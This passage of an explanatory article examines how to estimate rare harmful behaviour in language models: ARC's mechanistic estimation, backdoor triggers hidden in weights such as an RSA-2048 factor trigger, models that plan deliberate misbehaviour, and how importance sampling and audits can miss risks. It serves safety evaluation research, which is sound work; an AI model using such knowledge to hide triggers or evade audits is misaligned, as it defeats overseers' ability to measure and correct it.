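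Finding the explanation may also be difficult. Hilton says a backdoor may be impossible to find efficiently unless someone points it out. *A Mike's-Eye View* connects this to cryptography, where most researchers believe one can scramble a program so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights could hide a trigger this way, no efficient analysis of the finished weights would find it. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. In *Competing with sampling*, it conjectures that finding the explanation need take no longer than training, so the two together would take at most about twice as long as training alone. An outside evaluator who received only the finished weights could not use this approach.

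### Could good estimation be impossible?

In *Low Probability Estimation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, former ARC researcher David Matolcsi asks for the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random dictionary words, writes at least a hundred words and ends with "I want to kill you". He doubts that anyone could estimate it reliably, because a story could reach that ending in so many unlikely ways.

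The example is strong because it leaves out much of what makes realistic cases hard. The prompts are ten independent words, and a simple text comparison can replace the judge. The remaining difficulty comes from a trained model writing a hundred words, each of which affects the next. There are a vast number of small contributions and no single trigger to find. Matolcsi adds that if ChatGPT could search the web, the answer would also depend on what it found there.

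Steered proposals and other sampling methods might give a usable estimate for this example, since the ending is easy to check and the model can write it when steered. But they would work by finding cases of the behaviour, which mechanistic estimation is supposed to make unnecessary. When a listener raised interactive behaviour, Hilton agreed that an estimator would have to handle sampled text and calls to outside programs, and called this "scarily ambitious".

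Another of Matolcsi's objections applies even if the analysis of the model is perfect. Suppose the analysis shows that a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and that each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. How the properties correlate depends on what people write, so the model's weights may not contain that information.

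According to Matolcsi, ARC's usual reply is that an estimate only has to be as good as what the model itself "knows". A model that plans to misbehave when it sees a signal must have some expectation of how often the signal will appear, and an estimator that matched this expectation would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. Matolcsi answers that in a year at ARC he never worked out what "knows" means here. For accidental misbehaviour, he expects that the model usually has no such expectation to match. For deliberate misbehaviour, the task becomes extracting a belief that the model is hiding, an old unsolved problem that has little to do with following probabilities through layers.

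An estimate used only for training would not have to be accurate, as long as it fell when the real risk fell. One algorithm would look for input distributions on which the estimated risk is high, and training would push the estimate down. Matolcsi finds this use more promising, and thinks much simpler tools might already be useful for it. But training could also lower the estimate by exploiting its errors, without reducing the real risk.

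He wrote his post before the results on wide random networks, when ARC's evidence consisted of QLD, which had lost to importance sampling, and a theoretical result in a toy setting. Wu and colleagues have since beaten sampling on rare events in networks several layers deep, so mechanistic estimation can work in at least some cases. Their result doesn't address the ChatGPT example, where the difficulty comes from training and from sampled text, because their networks have neither.

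The hardest trigger in the post comes from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. He imagines a model that behaves well until a prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that nobody can yet factorise. Those factors have practically zero probability under any distribution that testers can sample from, so even a perfect estimate would also be practically zero. Hilton suggests that an estimator might work with a distribution defined only by a description, such as all inputs with a particular hash, even though nobody can produce such an input. Testers could describe prompts that contain the factors of RSA-2048 in the same way, but they would have to think of that trigger first.

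## What would an estimate cost on a frontier model, and how could it be checked?

The single-token benchmark was possible because its models are tiny. Running the four-layer model on a 30-token prompt takes about 8 × 10⁸ arithmetic operations, so running it on 2³² reference prompts takes about 3 × 10¹⁸.

Developers seldom publish the size of frontier models (the most capable models available at a given time), so suppose one has 100 billion active parameters, the weights it uses for each token. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a 1,000-token response takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, ignoring the prompt. Suppose also that a chip does 2 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour.

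| | Operations | Time on one chip | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 1 second | 0.06 cents |
| 2¹⁶ responses (an estimate) | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 18 hours | $36 |
| 2³² responses (a reference value) | 9 × 10²³ | 136 years | $2.4 million |

Almost anyone with access to the weights would have enough compute for the estimate. A large company would also have enough for a reference value, but the benchmark needed 24 sets of reference prompts, one for each combination of three models and eight input distributions. With models of this size, that would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the roughly 1.2 × 10²⁵ needed to train one such model on 20 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

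Query risks are more expensive to check because responses to one prompt give no reference value for another. Sampling 2³² responses to each of the 313 StrongREJECT requests would cost about $750 million. Agents cost more per sample because they write far more text. If a run takes a million tokens, 2¹⁶ runs would cost about $36,000 and 2³² runs about $2.4 billion, not counting the extra compute needed to attend to a long history.

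### What the call count leaves out

Wu and Hilton's budget counts model calls, so it does not reflect large differences in how much computation the methods need. Parulekar and Liu measured the time and arithmetic each method needs for one target token. The table shows their figures for the two-layer model and adds the time for 256 tokens.

| Method | Time per token | Operations per token | Time for 256 tokens |
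|---|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.3 seconds | 3 × 10¹² | 6 minutes |
| ITGIS | 72 seconds | 2 × 10¹³ | 5 hours |
| MHIS | 132 seconds | 7 × 10¹³ | 9 hours |
| GA-AMLS | 408 seconds | about 3 × 10¹⁵ | 29 hours |

The ITGIS count leaves out backward passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, ITGIS needs about as many operations as MHIS.

The QLD and GA-AMLS figures leave out the 65,536 forward passes that produce their stored activations, because one set of passes covers all the tokens. Those passes take about seven times as much arithmetic as one QLD estimate. QLD therefore saves little arithmetic on a single token compared with ITGIS's forward passes, and most of its advantage comes from estimating many tokens at once.

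GA-AMLS uses so much arithmetic on the two-layer model that naive sampling is a serious alternative. One GA-AMLS estimate takes as many operations as running the model on roughly eight million ordinary prompts, enough to expect eight hits for a token with probability 10⁻⁶. All 256 estimates together take about half as much arithmetic as running the 2³² reference prompts, which give a count for every token in the vocabulary.

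This comparison should favour GA-AMLS more on a large model. Each of its moves recomputes the logits, which takes about a seventh as much arithmetic as running the two-layer model on a whole prompt. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, 16,000-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, the fraction would be about a thousandth. GA-AMLS might then need little enough compute to use on a frontier model, but only for single-token events.

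Tuning also takes compute. Wu and Hilton tried nine temperatures on 100 tokens for each combination of search method, model and distribution. If every trial used the full budget, tuning took 900 searches, compared with 256 for the test itself. They expect tuning on more tokens, and rarer ones, would have moderately improved the results.

Judging whole responses requires additional computation. Angell and colleagues judged harmful requests with a fine-tuned version of Gemma-2B, which has about two billion parameters. A judge of that size needs about a fiftieth as much arithmetic to read a 1,000-token response as the 100-billion-parameter model needs to write it. But a judge as large as the tested model, which reads the response and then generates 1,000 tokens of reasoning, needs twice as much arithmetic as writing the response. In the sycophancy and hallucination tests, where the judge scored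 each response twice, the reference values alone took about 1.6 million judge calls.

Generating from a steered proposal also takes twice the compute if the proposal mixes the steered and original models at every token, because both models have to run throughout the response. However, calculating the importance weight then needs no extra pass.

Methods that use a random walk, such as MHIS, are slow however many chips are available, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. If generating and judging a response takes 20 seconds, a walk of 3,072 steps, the length used in MHIS, would take 17 hours. Running more walks in parallel reduces the number of steps to record from each, but every walk still needs its burn-in, which would take nearly six hours at 1,024 steps. If the walk gets stuck, as in the "New York" example, a burn-in of 10,000 steps would take more than two days.

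Splitting with eight levels takes 24 minutes at nine moves per level and 44 hours at a thousand, because the moves must run one after another. Importance sampling from a fixed steered proposal could generate every response at the same time, given enough chips.

### Scores that need the answers

The benchmark's way of scoring methods wouldn't work on a frontier model either, because Wu and Hilton needed the true probabilities to fit their adjustment curve, a·xᶜ + b. They fitted a separate curve for each method and distribution.

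If a method's estimates are always 100 times too high, their Itakura–Saito loss is 3.6, but setting a to 0.01 reduces it to zero. A method that returns zero for every token gets the same score as the best constant guess, because b supplies the constant. The published losses therefore measure how well a method tracks differences between tokens after a and b have corrected its overall level.

A safety team would usually have one behaviour and one raw estimate. If the estimate were 10⁻⁷, the team couldn't tell whether the method overestimates by a factor of 100 on that model and those prompts. The benchmark could fit its curves using hundreds of rare tokens with known probabilities, but nobody has a similar list of rare harmful behaviours.

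Parulekar and Liu designed their Shifted-Power Bregman loss to score raw estimates, including zeros. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

B(q, p) = ∫ (t − q) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from q to p.

They multiply this by q^(α − 2 − γ) and average over the targets. The three constants work as follows:

- α sets the balance between over- and underestimates. At 1.5, the loss treats them about equally, and higher values penalise underestimates more. With α = 2 and ε = 0, it is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. For auditing catastrophic risks, Parulekar and Liu suggest a value between 3 and 6.
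- γ gives extra weight to rare events. If γ is 1, the same relative error counts ten times as much for an event that is ten times rarer.
- ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

The loss is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster minimises expected loss by reporting their best estimate. But the penalty for an estimate of zero is partly arbitrary because it depends on the choice of ε. At α = 1.5 and the ε that Parulekar and Liu used, an estimate of zero adds about 30 to the total if the true probability is 10⁻⁹ and about 3,400 if it is 10⁻⁵. They found that the losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as ε increased, while the main comparisons between QLD and GA-AMLS hardly changed.

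This loss removes the need to adjust estimates using known answers, but calculating it still requires q. Researchers can therefore use it to compare methods on a benchmark, but not to score an estimate for a behaviour whose probability is unknown.

Even the benchmark's reference values have a relative error of about 48% at a probability of 10⁻⁹, 15% at 10⁻⁸ and 4.8% at 10⁻⁷. Reducing the error at 10⁻⁹ to 10% would take 10¹¹ samples. Generating them with the 100-billion-parameter model would take 2 × 10²⁵ operations, more than the training run.

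An error of 48% is small compared with the methods' errors, which are often tenfold or more, but the rarest targets can still affect a close ranking. On the two-layer model, QLD and GA-AMLS had nearly the same symmetric loss over all targets. Among tokens with at least 50 hits, Parulekar and Liu's figures give an average of about 31 for QLD and 51 for GA-AMLS. Leaving out the rarest tokens removes the noisiest references, but it also removes the cases where GA-AMLS does best, so noise alone doesn't explain the change in ranking.

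### Checking on more common behaviours

Without a reference value, the most obvious check is to test the method on behaviours common enough to count in sampled responses. Estimating a probability of 10⁻³ to within 10% by counting takes 100,000 responses, which cost about $56 on the model in the cost example. For a probability of 10⁻⁴, it takes a million responses, or about $560. A method that fails these tests is unlikely to work on rarer behaviours.

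Passing these checks is weaker evidence, because errors can grow as behaviours become rarer. On the four-layer model, QLD's symmetric loss was 9.9 for tokens with at least 2,000 reference hits (a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷ or more), the same as for a method that is always off by a factor of about 46. For tokens with 5 to 20 hits, the loss was 95, equivalent to a factor of about 2,500. GA-AMLS did worse than QLD on the more common group but much better on the rarest, so choosing between them based on the more common tokens would have led to the wrong method for the rarest.

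Testing at several levels of rarity gives more information. QLD's loss rose across all five of Parulekar and Liu's groups, from 9.9 to 33, 45, 72 and 95, so someone who could count only the more common groups would have had some warning. But there is no such warning for a hidden trigger. In the three-token example, the method might estimate every common behaviour correctly and still have no information about the trigger.

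Angell and colleagues could check their method only at probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ and above. In their comparison plots, they set every value below 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁶, so the plots can't show whether an estimate of 10⁻¹² is more accurate than one of 10⁻⁷.

### Building a case with a known answer

One could also create a rare behaviour with a known rate. For example, a prompt template could have three blanks, each filled independently from a list of 1,000 words, and the model could be fine-tuned to write an odd phrase whenever three chosen words appear together. The trigger would have probability 10⁻⁹. If the model writes the phrase on 950 of 1,000 prompts that contain the trigger, the behaviour has a probability of about 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Those 1,000 responses are enough to estimate it to within a few per cent.

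The model may also write the phrase on other prompts. About three prompts in a million contain exactly two of the words. If the model wrote the phrase on 1% of those, they would add 3 × 10⁻⁸ to the total, about thirty times the planted rate. To rule out an error of more than 10% from these prompts, testers would have to run about 100,000 of them without the model writing the phrase. The same test for prompts with none of the words would take about 30 billion prompts, so the phrase has to be odd enough that the model would never write it by chance.

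Planted behaviours may also differ from natural ones. Gradient searches fail on a sharp trigger but might work well on a behaviour with many small causes, and a search tuned to find planted triggers might miss natural failures. A useful test set would need both kinds of behaviour.

A tester can calculate some query risks exactly without fine-tuning the model. The probability that a model starts its response with a particular text is the product of the text's token probabilities, which one forward pass can compute. The tester could list fifty openings, none of which begins with another, and add up their probabilities to get an exact total, even one as small as 10⁻¹². The tester could then give the sampling method a yes-or-no check for those openings, but not the list itself, and compare its estimate with the exact total. This tests the sampling but not the judge, and a fixed list is much narrower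 than "any harmful response".

### When estimates agree

Repeating a run is a poor check, because GA-AMLS makes nearly the same errors each time. QLD's estimates vary even less between runs, but they can also be far off. Most of the errors recur because both methods reuse the same stored activations.

Agreement is better evidence when the methods fail for different reasons. Weighted ensemble sampling generates every token with the original model, whereas a steered proposal changes which tokens are likely. If both estimate a rate of 10⁻⁶, steering is less likely to have missed a major kind of response. Both methods would still use the same judge, input distribution and any user simulator, so an error in one of these could bias both estimates. With the judge from the earlier example, two perfect sampling methods would both estimate 10⁻⁴ when the true rate is 10⁻⁷.

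A forecast can also share errors with the result used to check it. Angell and colleagues used 30% of their 7,725 paraphrased requests to accurately forecast the highest risk among the other 70%. But they appear to have estimated the risks in both groups with the same importance sampling method, so if steering missed one kind of harmful response throughout, the forecast could still match the result.

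### A confident estimate that is ten times too low

Importance sampling has its own measure of reliability, the effective sample size. For weights w₁, w₂, …, it is

(Σw)² / Σw².

The effective sample size is 500 if 500 hits have equal weights, but about 1 if one weight is much larger than all the others together. A low value is a clear warning that the estimate is unreliable, though an estimate can also be unreliable when the value is high.

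Suppose a model can give a harmful answer in two ways. It answers directly with probability 10⁻⁶ and puts the same information in a story with probability 9 × 10⁻⁶, so the query risk is 10⁻⁵. Steering raises the probability of a direct answer to one half but leaves the probability of a story unchanged. Each direct answer then has weight 2 × 10⁻⁶, and each story has weight 1. The table shows what happens in runs of 1,000 responses.

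| | No story in the sample | One story in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| Estimate | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ |
| Reported standard error | 3% | 100% |
| Effective sample size of the hits | 500 | 1 |

As with the missed "green" prompts, almost every run gives an estimate that is too low, with a narrow confidence interval. Here the estimate is too low by a factor of ten. The effective sample size reveals the problem only in the few runs that include a story, where the estimate is 100 times too high.

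Another common check is that the average weight of all responses, harmful or not, should be 1. This check also fails to detect the missing stories here. They account for only nine millionths of the original model's responses, so the average is very close to 1 in nearly every run.

A harmful response from another source can have a large importance weight, which reveals that the proposal neglects an important kind of response. Suppose a tester finds one of the stories in real traffic or by naive sampling. Computing its weight takes one pass through each model and gives 1, which is 500,000 times the weight of a direct answer. Naive sampling would find such a story roughly once in 110,000 responses, which is feasible. At a risk of 10⁻⁹, such examples are much harder to get, and a response from a jailbreak or a differently steered model may not resemble what the original model would write.

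Dividing an importance sampling estimate by 20 gives a lower bound on the probability of a flagged response, with at least 95% confidence. The estimate is never negative and is correct on average, so it has at most a 5% chance of being 20 or more times the true probability. There is no similar upper bound, because nothing limits how much of that probability the proposal can miss.

Naive sampling can give an upper bound, but often a very loose one. The lower bound for Angell and colleagues' very low Phi-4 estimate is 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Sampling 10,000 responses and finding them all harmless would give an upper bound nine orders of magnitude higher.
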